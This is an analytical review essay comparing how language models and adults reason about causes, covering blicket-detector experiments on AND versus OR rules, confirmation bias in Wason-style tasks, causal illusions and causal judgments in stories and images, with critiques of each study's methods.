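Several teams have tested whether language models follow Bayes' rule when a prompt contains new evidence, and their answers differ. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, showed models the results of flipping a biased coin. The models often started with poor priors, which caused most of their errors, but updated roughly as Bayes' rule requires. The flips also influenced the models more than explicit instructions about how the coin was biased. Imran and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, compared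 pretrained models from five families and found that the larger and more capable ones updated more consistently with Bayes' rule.

By contrast, *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that models generally violated Bayes' rule across a range of scenarios. A model can violate the rule by changing its beliefs too much or too little, but a model that sticks with OR can only err by changing them too little. *AutoDiscovery* (2025), a study of automated scientific research, describes a model that changed its beliefs too much. The model had a strong prior belief in a hypothesis, but after it read new experimental evidence, its confidence fell to 0.51, as if it had never held the prior. Combining the prior with the evidence by Bayes' rule gave 0.74.

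A model that revises its priors this easily should have accepted the AND rule after AND training, so these findings offer little support for a general failure to update. But evidence about a coin is easier to use than evidence about a machine, because each flip counts for or against a belief by itself, while the training events rule out an OR machine only in combination. A model that doesn't detect the contradiction will look resistant to updating, even if it would have updated after detecting it.

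### Making a model list its hypotheses

If the models' main problem is a skewed prior, giving them a flatter one should help. GX-Chen and colleagues tried this with a method they call hypothesis sampling. They prompt the model to write different hypotheses as short computer programs, each predicting whether the light will be on for any arrangement of objects. Every distinct hypothesis gets the same weight, so an AND rule counts as much as an OR rule even if the model assigns the OR rule a higher probability.

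The model then picks a move that should disprove hypotheses on the list. After each move, ordinary software runs the programs against the full record and discards any that get a past result wrong. If none remain, the model writes more. At the end, it answers the questions about blickets with access to both the remaining and the discarded hypotheses.

The researchers tested lists of 16, 32, 64 and 96 hypotheses in the eight-object game. Longer lists led to better exploration and more accurate answers, and with enough hypotheses the models did as well under the AND rule as under the OR rule. The method also reduced the difference in how long GPT-4o explored under the two rules.

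This fits the idea of a skewed prior, but the method changes other things too. The prompt limits the model to hypotheses in which either one blicket or all of them must be on the machine. This in effect names the OR and AND rules, whereas the ordinary game mentions only "some hidden rule", so the method may have worked by revealing that an AND rule was possible. Having software check the hypotheses also prevents mistakes like GPT-4o's incorrect recall of an object lighting the machine alone. Separating these effects would have required a version of the ordinary game that named both rules and changed nothing else.

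*Failing to Falsify* tests a remedy that reveals less about the task, since its prompt mentions neither blickets nor the possible rules. The prompt asks which objects are "relevant", and one version also advises the model to pick a feature of its current guess and test the opposite. Among models that reason before answering, this advice raised the success rate by about nine percentage points on average, and Qwen3-32B improved from 57% to 86%. Models that answered without reasoning first gained almost nothing overall. Better tests clearly help some models, as one would expect if search is part of the problem. But the published rates combine AND, OR and "exactly one" rules, so they don't show whether the advice narrowed the gap between AND and OR.

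### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a machine that changes its rule

*Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (Alderete, Benthall and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the missing comparison, although it was studying something else. It tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, with a prompt that describes both rules and asks which objects are blickets and which rule applies. The model was right every time on ordinary AND and OR machines without further help, so the preference for OR does not appear in every capable model. Sonnet 4.5 may have succeeded because the prompt names the AND rule, because the model is stronger than GPT-4o, or because there were at most five objects.

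Since the ordinary test was too easy, Alderete and colleagues made the machine change its rule partway through. It starts as an AND machine, which needs both A and B to activate. After a set number of successful activations, usually three, it switches to a new rule without warning. The model must detect that its answer no longer works and start again.

The experiment compared three versions of the agent. The first had only the task description. The second also had a "context graph", a kind of flow chart with instructions to test single objects, then combinations, then evaluate hypotheses and verify the answer. The third had the flow chart and a set of monitors, run by the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5, which checked for signs of anything unexpected. If a monitor detected a change of rule, it sent the agent a message saying so and added a new stage to the flow chart.

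When the new rule was an OR rule with C as the only blicket, all three versions found it in at least 97% of the games where they saw the machine work after the change. In a harder test, the new rule required C, D and E together. Each version played 50 games of up to 75 steps.

| Version | Correct overall | Answered just as the rule changed | Correct after seeing the new rule at work |
|---|---|---|---|
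| Task description only | 70% | 14% | 22 of 30 (73%) |
| With flow chart | 68% | 28% | 31 of 33 (94%) |
| With flow chart and monitors | 90% | 6% | 41 of 43 (95%) |

The middle column counts games in which the agent made its third successful activation and then answered immediately. The rule had just changed, so the answer was always wrong, but the agent had seen no evidence of the change. Alderete and colleagues exclude these games when they judge reasoning, as well as games in which the agent answered before the change and was always right.

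Alderete and colleagues conclude that the two additions had separate effects. The flow chart improved reasoning about the new rule, and the monitors kept the agent from stopping too soon. The evidence for the monitors' effect is fairly strong, since adding them cut the share of badly timed answers from 28% to 6%. The evidence for the flow chart is weaker. The improvement from 73% to 94% is only just statistically significant, and it compares different selections of games, because each version of the agent chose when to stop. Alderete and colleagues also adopted this way of scoring after seeing earlier results and refined both the test and the agents over many rounds.

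The agent's mistakes do not support their explanation that the flow chart helps by overcoming the preference for OR that GX-Chen and colleagues found. In all eight of the games that the unaided agent got wrong after seeing the new rule at work, it named all five objects as blickets. A preference for single causes would lead it to name too few. The agent had apparently noticed that the rule was different, but its search failed because it did not remove objects one by one to find out which were unnecessary.

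The unaided agent did update. In the harder test, no version gave the old answer of A and B once it had seen the new rule at work, and the unaided agent adapted in most of these games without a monitor to tell it that the rule had changed. The monitors' message, like the prompt for hypothesis sampling, gives the model part of what it is supposed to discover. The full version's success is therefore clearer evidence that Sonnet 4.5 can use such a hint than that it can revise its own assumptions.

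The additions did not help with every kind of surprise. When the order of placing objects on the machine mattered, the unaided agent solved 20% of games and the full version 30%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the correct objects lit the machine only 70% of the time, all three versions scored between 73% and 77%. A monitor detected that the machine was unreliable in 77% of those games, but the agent still could not reliably tell a blicket that had failed to work from a non-blicket.

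## Do adults keep the preference when they run their own tests?

The adults in Berkeley and Lima watched an experimenter put objects on a machine, but the models in GX-Chen and colleagues' main game had to choose their own tests. Those models did worse under AND rules, but no adults had played the same game for comparison. In 2026, Samiei and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the earlier study, let adults and six language models run whatever tests they liked on a machine with four objects, two of which were causes. Most adults worked out the answer even when the rule was AND.

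### Choosing, watching and proposing

The researchers ran the game online and called the causes "nexioms" so that nobody would recognise the blicket test. Players could test any combination of objects on the machine, and they stopped when they thought they had seen enough. They then said which objects were nexioms. The researchers waited until after that to describe two possible rules, that the machine needs all the nexioms or that any one will do, and to ask which was correct.

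Samiei and colleagues recruited 306 adults aged 22 to 35 and divided them into three groups of 102. Half of each group had an AND machine and half an OR machine. The explorers chose their own tests. Each watcher was paired with an explorer and saw that person's tests and results. The proposers proposed their own tests but saw the results of an explorer's tests. The table shows how each group did with the AND machine.

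| Group | Identified exactly the right objects | Chose the right rule |
|---|---|---|
| Explorers | 69% | 82% |
| Watchers | 45% | 69% |
| Proposers | 12% | 57% |

Someone who guessed would choose the right rule half the time and name exactly the right objects about 6% of the time.

Of the 51 explorers, 35 were right about the objects, compared with 23 of the 51 watchers, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. On the rule, 42 explorers and 35 watchers were right, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Better evidence cannot explain the explorers' higher scores, because the watchers saw the same evidence.

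Samiei and colleagues attribute the difference between explorers and watchers to explorers being able to test whatever they are unsure about at that moment, while watchers see the results of tests someone else chose. Another possibility is that paid online participants pay less attention when they have nothing to do. Comparing explorers with watchers can't distinguish between these explanations.

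The proposers had to think of tests throughout, but only about six of the 51 identified the right objects, and the group's choice of rule was close to chance. If planning tests were enough to help people learn, the proposers should have done at least as well as the watchers. Samiei and colleagues conclude that people need to see the results of the tests they choose.

How much this finding shows depends on whether the proposers also saw which objects had produced each outcome, which the study's description leaves unclear. Suppose a proposer suggests testing object 1 alone while the explorer tests objects 2 and 4, and the machine lights up. A proposer who sees only the light has good reason to call object 1 a nexiom. In that case, the 12% shows only that false evidence misleads people, which is unsurprising. If the proposers also saw the explorer's combination, they had all the information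 the watchers had, and making their own proposals somehow interfered with using it, which would be more surprising.

### Why an OR believer's own tests can help

People sometimes keep their first idea even when they run their own tests. *Failing to Falsify* describes a well-known example, Peter Wason's 1960 study. Wason showed 29 people the numbers 2, 4, 6 and told them that the numbers followed a hidden rule. The rule was that the numbers increased. People proposed other triples and learned whether each one fitted. Only six named the right rule at the first attempt. The others had mostly tried triples that fitted their guess, about four for every one that contradicted it.

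This habit does less harm in the nexiom game than in the number task. Someone who guesses "even numbers going up" and tries 8, 10, 12 will hear "yes" every time, because the true rule is broader than the guess. In the nexiom game, an AND rule is narrower than an OR rule, so tests meant to confirm OR can disprove it. Someone who expects an OR rule will naturally put each of the four objects on the machine alone. If the rule is AND, the machine stays dark all four times, and once any combination lights it, OR is ruled out.

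Active exploration may therefore help with AND rules partly because a mistaken player is likely to find the right evidence by accident. Four objects also allow only 16 combinations. The explorers' success doesn't show that adults would do as well when a wrong belief leads them to uninformative tests.

### How much of the preference remains

After AND training, 25% of the Berkeley adults called object D a blicket, while 82% of the explorers chose the AND rule. Much of this difference must come from something other than agency, because 69% of the watchers also chose the AND rule, and they were as passive as the Berkeley adults. Samiei and colleagues, by contrast, attribute adults' earlier failures largely to passive observation.

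The form of the question explains part of this. Choosing between two named rules is easier than answering a question about D, because people who had never thought of an AND rule can recognise it once they hear it described. Guessing also inflates the score. If everyone who didn't know the rule picked at random, only 38% of watchers knew it, although 69% chose correctly. For explorers, the figure would fall from 82% to 64%. The question about objects is a better measure here because people answered it before hearing the two rules.

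Samiei and colleagues describe the watchers' condition as a replication of the older experiments with ambiguous evidence, but the watchers also had better evidence. They saw an explorer's tests, which often showed how the machine worked clearly enough to overcome even a strong prior. An adult could therefore start out firmly expecting single causes, solve the AND game, and still expect a single cause from the next machine.

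The results show some signs of such an expectation, though the numbers are small. Of the 51 explorers with an AND machine, 34 got both the objects and the rule right, compared with 48 of 51 with an OR machine. The reported percentages imply that nine of the 17 who failed with an AND machine had chosen the OR rule. At most three people with an OR machine chose the AND rule.

Those 17 people also seem to have stopped early. Adults ran an average of 9.6 tests with an AND machine and 6.4 with an OR machine, while those who solved the AND game averaged 11.2. If these averages cover the same people, those who failed averaged only about six tests, roughly as many as adults ran with an OR machine. More evidence might have helped them. In separate studies, Liquin and Gopnik found that children explored more than adults, and that adults given the kind of evidence children collect learned as children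 do.

### Earlier adults who chose their own tests

Adults have had trouble with AND rules when running their own tests, not only as passive observers. In *Exploring Causal Overhypotheses in Active Learning* (Jiang and Lucas, 2021), 212 adults ran their own blicket tests online, with 45 seconds for each machine. After one or two practice machines, they faced a final machine with nine new blocks, four of which were blickets. The final machine sometimes followed the same rule as the practice and sometimes did not. People identified the blickets less accurately when the final rule was AND, which here meant that any two blickets together would activate the machine.

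The time limit probably made this worse. Testing each of the nine blocks alone is enough to solve the OR version, but the AND version has 36 possible pairs, too many to try in 45 seconds. Participants' first tests are more revealing because they chose them before learning anything about the new blocks. After OR practice, people mostly began with a single block, while after AND practice they tended to begin with more than one.

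Jiang and Lucas also ran a small follow-up in which people learned an AND rule by running their own tests, then rated how likely object D was to be a blicket, from 0 to 10. The average rating was 7.4 after AND training, compared with 1.25 after OR training. The published statistics imply that only nine people took part, five with AND training and four with OR. No group learned the AND rule by watching, so the follow-up can't show that running the tests made the difference. It does show that at least a few adults can apply a learned AND rule to new objects.

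*Actively learning to learn causal relationships* (Jiang and Lucas, 2022) reports a larger experiment that tracked what 250 adults expected as they went along. After practice with one of several rules, each person tested six new blocks on an AND machine. Jiang and Lucas then compared computer models by how well each model predicted a person's next test from the 64 possible combinations of blocks. Random guessing would give the chosen test a probability of about 0.016.

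| Assumption about the learner | Average probability given to the test people chose |
|---|---|
| Considers only a reliable OR rule | 0.018 |
| Considers many rules, but starts afresh with each machine | 0.058 |
| Considers many rules and carries over what practice taught | 0.053 |

People who run their own tests clearly don't act as if OR were the only possible rule. Whether they carry an AND rule over to new objects is less clear. A model that starts afresh with new objects gave the best predictions on average, but a model that carries the rule over best fit the largest number of individuals. Jiang and Lucas illustrate starting afresh with a participant who had practised on an AND machine but still began the next one by testing single blocks. So some adults seem to go back to expecting one cause whenever the objects change, then drop that expectation once their tests contradict it.

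### Six models against the explorers

Samiei and colleagues gave the same game to six models from 2024 and 2025. Each model played 24 games per rule, four for each of the six possible pairs of nexioms. A game counts as solved only if the model gets both the objects and the rule right. The paper lists the two DeepSeek models as "deepseek-reasoner" and "deepseek-chat", the names GX-Chen and colleagues had used for R1 and V3.

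| Player | AND games solved | OR games solved | Average tests in solved AND games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult explorers | 34 of 51 (67%) | 48 of 51 (94%) | 11.2 |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 (92%) | 24 of 24 (100%) | 10.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15 of 24 (63%) | 23 of 24 (96%) | 10.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 (42%) | 19 of 24 (79%) | 13.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8 of 24 (33%) | 24 of 24 (100%) | 8.0 |
| o4-mini | 6 of 24 (25%) | 18 of 24 (75%) | 7.5 |
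| DeepSeek-V3 | 1 of 24 (4%) | 11 of 24 (46%) | 12.0 |

GPT-5 beat the average adult on AND rules, by 92% to 67%. Samiei and colleagues describe GPT-5 more cautiously as close to the adults, and stress that even strong models generally remained below the "top human" group. They picked that group, six people per rule, from those with perfect scores, so no model could have beaten it. A fair comparison would use GPT-5's best six games, which would also be perfect.

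GPT-5's lead over the average adult is still less certain than it would be with 24 independent games. The researchers set the models to always give their most probable output, so four games with the same pair of nexioms may have gone much the same way, which makes the result closer to a test on six problems than on 24.

The gap between the two rules is better evidence of whether the models are adult-like. The explorers solved 27 percentage points fewer games under AND than under OR. The gap was 67 points for DeepSeek-R1, 50 for o4-mini, 42 for DeepSeek-V3, 38 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 33 for GPT-5 mini, but only 8 for GPT-5. Five of the six models thus had a larger gap than the adults who did the same task. These five look adult-like compared with the adults in Berkeley, who only watched. Compared with the explorers, DeepSeek-R1 seems to have a stronger form of a mild human difficulty with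 AND rules, and GPT-5 hardly has that difficulty.

### Near misses and the choice of tests

When a model named the wrong set of objects, it had usually misjudged just one of the four, which was less common among adults. Of the 17 explorers who failed under AND, the percentages imply that eight got both the rule and the objects wrong, eight got only the objects wrong, and one got only the rule wrong.

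Because the scoring requires the exact set, a near miss counts the same as a blind guess, and the table makes models such as DeepSeek-R1 look further from the right answer than they were. The scoring also hides what kind of mistake a model made. A model that names one nexiom and leaves out its partner has answered as if it expected a single cause. But if it names both and adds a bystander, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in Alderete and colleagues' hardest games, it has accepted that several causes act together and stopped before ruling out the extra object. Samiei and colleagues' categories don't separate these errors, so the models' low AND scores don't by themselves show a preference for OR.

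According to the paper's summary, the models often explored less efficiently than people. Measured by the number of tests, this is true of Gemini 2.5 Flash but not of GPT-5, which solved AND games with slightly fewer tests than the average successful adult. DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini used even fewer, but they solved so few games that their averages may mostly reflect games where they got lucky. The six top humans averaged 8.5 tests. Leaving out each object in turn takes only four tests, but that may not be enough for a player who doesn't yet know the rule.

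People and the better models ordered their tests similarly. Under an OR rule, both mainly tested one or two objects at a time. Under an AND rule, the average adult moved gradually from single objects to pairs, while the top-performing adults moved quickly to well-chosen combinations. GPT-5's approach was partly similar, as it changed how many objects it combined as it learned more.

Samiei and colleagues also write that models "do not consistently gain from choosing their own interventions". Their experiment can't establish this, because they describe no condition in which a model read somebody else's tests. The nearest evidence is from GX-Chen and colleagues, whose models answered AND questions more accurately from an ideal program's tests than from GPT-4o's. This can't be compared directly with the finding that adults did worse with another person's tests than with their own, because the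 ideal program's tests were better than GPT-4o's, while the adult watchers and explorers had identical evidence. A proper comparison would give one copy of a model the record of another copy's tests and see if its answers got worse.

### Models released since GPT-5

The newest model with published blicket results appears to be Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. Its perfect record on Alderete and colleagues' ordinary machines is well above the explorers' 67%, but the model was told the two possible rules at the start and the explorers only afterwards. There appear to be no blicket results for models released since mid-2026. Those models would probably do well on games this small, given how GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 performed. Their answers about object D are harder to predict, since a model can solve every game with decisive evidence and still favour one cause when the evidence is ambiguous.

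Other tests of active causal learning give mixed hints about newer models. In the lever puzzle in *Grounding Before Generalizing* (2026), people and models have 30 attempts to find three ways to open a door. Four of the seven levers do nothing. Models that received the puzzle as text found solutions at least as efficiently as people did. But each attempt consists of moving two levers and then trying the door, so players don't have to discover that one lever is not enough.

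Deb, Shah and Krishnan (2026), in *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 a harder problem: working out which variables in a simulated system affect which others, using a limited number of interventions. The score combined the share of reported links that were right with the share of true links that were found. Sonnet 4.6 got 31.7% and GPT-5.4 got 22.9%, compared with 42.7% for a standard algorithm and 23.6% for a randomly drawn diagram. Deb and colleagues present these figures as a check on a new benchmark that still needs calibration, and they tested no people. The models typically reported too many links, whereas a learner who settles for a single cause would probably report too few.

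## Does the resemblance hold in other causal judgments?

People also infer causal links that do not exist, as the models did on Deb and colleagues' benchmark. Psychologists have studied this and several other ways adults misjudge causes, and since 2023 researchers have given some of the same tests to language models. The results and the quality of the comparison with people vary by task.

### A pill that makes no difference

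Suppose 200 people have the same illness and half of them take a pill. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, give this example of what might happen:

| | Recovered | Did not recover |
|---|---|---|
| Took the pill | 40 | 60 |
| Did not take it | 40 | 60 |

Psychologists measure the relationship with a number called contingency:

ΔP = P(recovery | pill) − P(recovery | no pill)

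Here the difference is 40/100 − 40/100 = 0, so the records are no evidence that the pill works. Yet people who see such records one patient at a time tend to say that it helps. Psychologists call this the illusion of causality. According to *Causal Illusions in the Service of Political Attitudes*, the illusion is especially strong when most patients recover or when most take the pill. In both cases, many patients take the pill and get better, if only by chance.

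The belief that the pill works is sometimes reasonable. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* describes participants who assumed that the untreated patients had stronger immunity or a milder illness. If that were true, the pill must have helped, because the treated patients recovered just as often despite being at a disadvantage.

Carro and colleagues gave three 2024 models, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, 1,000 sets of records with a contingency of zero. Each set listed 20 to 100 patients. The models had to rate the treatment with only a number, from 0 ("non-effective") to 100 ("totally effective"). The average rating was 76 for GPT-4o mini, 41 for Claude and 33 for Gemini. GPT-4o mini never gave a rating of 0, while Claude did so 4.6% of the time and Gemini 20.5%.

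Carro and colleagues count any answer above 0 as an illusion, which is too strict because a small set of records can't rule out a small benefit. Suppose ten people take a pill, ten do not, and 40% of each group recover. A learner with no prior expectation, who counts any possible harm as zero benefit, should still expect the pill to add about 8 percentage points to the recovery rate. With 100 patients, the figure is about 4. This uncertainty could justify an answer of 5 or 10, but not 76.

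The models rated invented treatments at least as highly as familiar ones, such as paracetamol for fever, so knowledge of real medicines doesn't explain the high ratings either.

The scale has no negative half, so a model that is unsure can only err upwards, which may have raised the ratings. *Unidirectional rating scales overestimate the illusory causation phenomenon* makes the same criticism of experiments on people. The models also could not count the patients in writing before they answered. Every treatment in the experiment was ineffective, so nobody knows how the models would have rated an effective one. If GPT-4o mini had rated an effective drug 95, its rating of 76 for an ineffective one would at least show that it took the records into account.

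Carro and colleagues didn't test people, and they consider the methods of existing human studies too different for a fair comparison. The models err in the same direction as people, but the experiment can't show whether their error is larger.

*Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (Carro, Gauna Selasco and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper from the same project, includes two other tasks. In one, the three models acted as journalists and wrote headlines for 1,000 research abstracts about absurd correlations, such as one between the popularity of a first name and a share price. Claude implied a cause in 17.5% of its headlines, Gemini in 28.9% and GPT-4o mini in 35.4%. An earlier study had found such exaggeration in 22% of press releases written by people. The models' rates were therefore roughly comparable to the human rate, but the people were not writing about absurd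 correlations, which should be easier to recognise as coincidences.

The other task was about superstitions. The models read, for example, that breaking a mirror is said to bring seven years of bad luck, and two testimonies that gave reasons to doubt it. They then estimated how likely the bad luck was, given the broken mirror. Their answers averaged 57 for GPT-4o mini, 27 for Claude and 14 for Gemini. Carro and colleagues again treat 0 as the correct answer, but bad luck also happens to people who haven't broken a mirror. Someone who rejects the superstition should give the ordinary probability of bad luck, so these answers are poor evidence of an illusion.

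### Two groups with equally good records

Mai, Shao and colleagues (October 2026) compared models with people in *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*. They gave each of three tasks to 100 people and collected 100 answers per task from each of nine models. The models ranged from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in late 2025.

In the first task, participants read 39 statements about the behaviour of two animal communities. The larger community had 18 good acts and 8 bad ones, and the smaller had 9 and 4, so the proportion of good acts was the same in both. Participants then chose a teammate from one of the communities. The second task was similar, but participants read good and bad news about two companies and chose where to invest. In the third, participants read about pairs of events that might be connected, such as a surge of emails before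 a decision about a promotion. They rated the connection from 1 to 7, where 4 meant "uncertain".

| | Chose the smaller community | Chose the smaller company | Average rating of the connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 46% | 40% | 4.34 |
| Average of nine models | 15% | 31% | 5.37 |
| GPT-5 | 13% | 9% | 5.54 |
| GPT-5.2 | 12% | 43% | 6.24 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 28% | 37% | 4.14 |

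Mai and colleagues conclude that most models see illusory patterns more strongly than people do. For the first two tasks, this conclusion goes too far, because there is a sensible reason to choose the larger group. Someone who begins with no idea how well a group behaves should estimate a 67.9% chance of good behaviour after seeing 18 good acts out of 26, and 66.7% after seeing 9 out of 13. The difference is tiny, but anyone who acts on it will choose the larger group every time, so a forced choice can't distinguish this slight preference from a strong illusion.

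A control test partly answers this objection. Mai and colleagues gave the larger community a slightly worse record (16 good acts and 8 bad), so that the smaller one became the better choice. GPT-5.2 then chose the smaller community in 31% of its answers, up from 12%, but it still usually chose the larger one. When the communities had equally many statements and the same proportion of good acts, it chose the originally smaller community 41% of the time. The number of statements therefore seems to have influenced GPT-5.2, though less than the original 12% suggests. Caution could also explain some of the preference, because a longer record leaves less uncertainty about how a community behaves. Mai and colleagues report these controls only for models, so the results don't show whether people would have done better.

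The third task is the closest to a causal judgment, and its results are harder to explain away. GPT-5.2 rated the connection 2.55 when the supposed cause came after the effect, 6.24 when the evidence was ambiguous and 6.98 when the story included direct evidence. It distinguished the cases but rated suggestive timing almost as highly as direct evidence. People averaged 4.34 on the ambiguous stories, only slightly above "uncertain". A rating of 4 may not be the only correct answer, since a suspicious coincidence can make a connection probable, but people and models read the same stories, so this doesn't explain why their ratings differed.

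Chain-of-thought reduced the gaps but did not close them. The models' average rating of the connection fell from about 24% above the human average to 11% above it. Among the causal tasks in this section, this is the clearest case of models exaggerating a human tendency, and one of the newest models tested showed it strongly.

### A cause in the middle of a chain

In one story, high interest rates lead to more loan defaults, which lead to more inflation (a chain, A → C → B). In another, loan defaults cause both inflation and some other effect (a common cause, A ← C → B). If someone already knows that defaults have risen, the chance that they will raise inflation should be the same in both stories, because it shouldn't matter what caused the defaults or what else they cause.

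*Chain Versus Common Cause* (Keshmirian, Willig and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people follow this principle. About 320 adults read stories of one type and rated how likely C was to lead to B on a 100-point scale. A control group read only that C leads to B. The team then put the same questions to three models from 2022 and 2023: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, and Luminous Supreme Control, which was made by the German company Aleph Alpha. The table shows the differences in average ratings.

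| Comparison | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Chain minus common cause | 8.7 points | 2.7 points |
| Chain minus control | 7.5 points | 12.5 points |
| Common cause minus control | no reliable difference | 9.8 points |

Keshmirian and colleagues suggest that people see the middle event as a mechanism connecting the other two and therefore as more dependable. They conclude that the models have a similar bias and that people therefore do not learn theirs only by acting on the world.

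The averages support a weaker conclusion. People gave a higher rating only when C was in the middle of a chain, whereas the models gave a higher rating whenever the story had a third event, and only slightly more when the events formed a chain. The length of the story alone may have raised the models' ratings.

The resemblance also depends on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. At temperature zero, GPT-4 gave similar answers for chains and common causes. The models matched people best at temperatures above 1, which make unlikely answers more common than the model's own probabilities would. Keshmirian and colleagues measured the match by how far the answers for one structure would have to shift to become the answers for the other. This distance counts shifts in either direction, so random variation can increase it.

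The human effect is not very secure either. The differences between the chain and the other two conditions were statistically significant, but their Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit a real difference and no difference, were 0.71 and 0.86. Values this close below 1 slightly favour no difference. The study is therefore weak evidence of a shared bias. Dettki and colleagues later found that most newer models respected independence in colliders better than students did.

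### Tests that fit the current guess

Most people in Wason's number task tested triples that fitted their guess about the rule behind 2, 4, 6. *Failing to Falsify* adapts this task for eight models from 2024 and 2025, and tests three of them both with and without a reasoning mode.

Each game starts with three numbers that fit several rules. For example, 97, 67 and 37 are all prime, all positive and in descending order. Suppose the hidden rule is "all positive" and the model guesses "all prime". If it tests 89, 67, 13, the answer is yes, as it would be for any three primes. Testing 8, 6, 4 would disprove the guess, because the answer would still be yes even though none of these numbers is prime. The model has the same 45 turns of guessing and testing as in the blicket version, and it succeeds if any of its guesses is right.

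The measure of confirmation bias is the ratio of tests that contradict the current guess to tests that fit it. In Wason's study, people who were right at their first attempt averaged 1.79, and those who were wrong averaged 0.24. All the models were below 1. The table gives the models' ratios and success rates over 80 games, and their success rates with two remedies that psychologists had developed for people.

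| Model | Ratio | Success | Success when told to try opposites | Success when looking for two rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.66 | 73% | 78% | 78% |
| QwQ-32B | 0.36 | 50% | 59% | 58% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning | 0.14 | 41% | 61% | 60% |
| Qwen3-32B, no reasoning | 0.50 | 33% | 36% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 0.25 | 11% | 16% | 14% |

The "opposites" remedy is the advice used in the blicket version, to pick a feature and test its opposite. In the "two rules" remedy, triples that fit the hidden rule are called DAX and those that don't are called MED, and the model looks for a rule for each, so that one answer no longer seems like a success and the other a failure. Across the six reasoning settings, the remedies raised average success from 42% to 56%. Without reasoning, the opposites remedy raised success slightly, and the two rules remedy lowered it somewhat.

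Models with higher ratios tended to succeed more often, but the ratio is only part of the explanation. Turning on Qwen3-32B's reasoning raised the share of games it solved from 33% to 41%, even though its ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14, meaning it tested its guesses less critically. Presumably it drew better conclusions from the answers.

Tests that fit a guess can still disprove it when the true rule is narrower than the guess, as in the nexiom game. *Failing to Falsify* uses mostly broad rules, for which such tests are less useful. A low ratio in that paper's game therefore shows a habit that makes the rule harder to find there but might do little harm elsewhere.

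In the blicket version of the game, models with higher ratios again tended to do better. To try to make the remedy permanent, the researchers trained two Qwen3 models on tests that the models had proposed when given the opposites advice, then removed the advice. Both models improved at the number task and at the blicket task, which they had not practised, though less than when they received the advice directly. The smaller model also became better at correcting its mistakes in mathematics. With up to five retries, it solved 60% of the problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, up from 33% before the training.

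Like people, the models tend to choose tests that fit their guess, and some of the remedies that help people also help the models. The success rates are harder to compare because the procedures differed. Wason told people when a guess was wrong and let them test as often as they liked before guessing again. The models received no feedback on their guesses but had to make dozens of them.

### Choosing the cause in a story

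Suzy is sitting on a merry-go-round horse that can hold only one child. Billy climbs on too, although he is not allowed to, and the horse breaks under their combined weight. Did Billy cause it to break?

Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) use this story in *MoCa* to show how people choose among causes. Most people say yes, although the horse would have held Billy by himself. People tend to choose the event that broke a rule or was unusual. *Synergizing Large Language Models and Theory for Human-like Causal Reasoning* (2025) lists other influences, including tendencies to blame someone who acted rather than someone who failed to act, and to pick later events over earlier ones.

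The story follows an AND rule, since it takes both children to break the horse. People understand this and still single out Billy, so naming one cause does not show that someone has assumed an OR rule. This is another reason to ask people and models how they would start a blicket machine, and not just which objects are blickets.

Nie and colleagues collected 144 causal stories from 20 psychology papers and asked 25 people a yes-or-no question about each. They labelled a story "yes" if more than 60% answered yes, "no" if fewer than 40% did, and "ambiguous" otherwise. GPT-4 matched the label for 43.1% of the stories, the highest score of any model they tested but not much above the 34.7% that always answering "no" would have matched. On another measure, which compares a random "yes" story with a random "no" story, GPT-4 gave the "yes" story the higher score about 61% of the time, where guessing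 would give 50%.

The stories also show which details influenced each answer. People were about 25 percentage points more likely to call an event a cause when it was abnormal. Abnormality had an even larger effect on the answers of OpenAI's text-davinci-003, but no effect on those of the smallest models. Broken rules influenced people's answers more than unusual events that broke no rule. The same was true of GPT-4 and Claude v1, but the reverse was true of text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT. Models from one company can therefore differ from people in different ways, which an overall agreement score doesn't show.

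Newer work has looked more at responsibility and blame than at causes, and it often finds a closer match. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), people and models rated responsibility in a healthcare story on a five-point scale. When rating responsibility for a disease, reasoning models averaged 3.91, people 3.94 and models without reasoning 3.66. On a question about deprivation, the averages were 3.55, 3.56 and 3.23, in the same order. Despite the similar averages, models and people could still be responding to different details, which was the problem Nie and colleagues found.

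*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) comes closer to testing this by changing one influence at a time. Anger makes people assign more blame, even when its source has nothing to do with the case. When researchers steered models towards anger with reasoning mode on, the models also tended to assign more blame and recommend harsher punishment. With reasoning mode off, the effect weakened, vanished or reversed in some models. *Road Rage Against the Machine* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that models and people also share a tendency to blame driverless cars more.

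All such results depend on how researchers present the options. Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that relabeling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" changed models' moral judgments. They conclude that some earlier findings about the morality of language models do not hold up. A match with people's judgments is more convincing if it persists across such changes.

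### Causes in pictures

People often judge causes from what they see. Most adults can look at a picture of a wooden block tower and estimate which blocks would fall if someone pulled one out. *Visual cognition in multimodal large language models* (Schulze Buschoff, Akata and colleagues, 2025) gave this task to five models that accept images, including GPT-4V and Claude 3 Opus.

GPT-4V and a small open model, Fuyu-8B, estimated how many blocks would fall better than a simple baseline and came close to human accuracy. The models also rated how responsible one block was for keeping the others up. GPT-4V's ratings explained only about 3% of the variation in people's ratings, while the average human rating explained about 27% of the variation in individual ratings. The other four models each gave the same rating to every picture.

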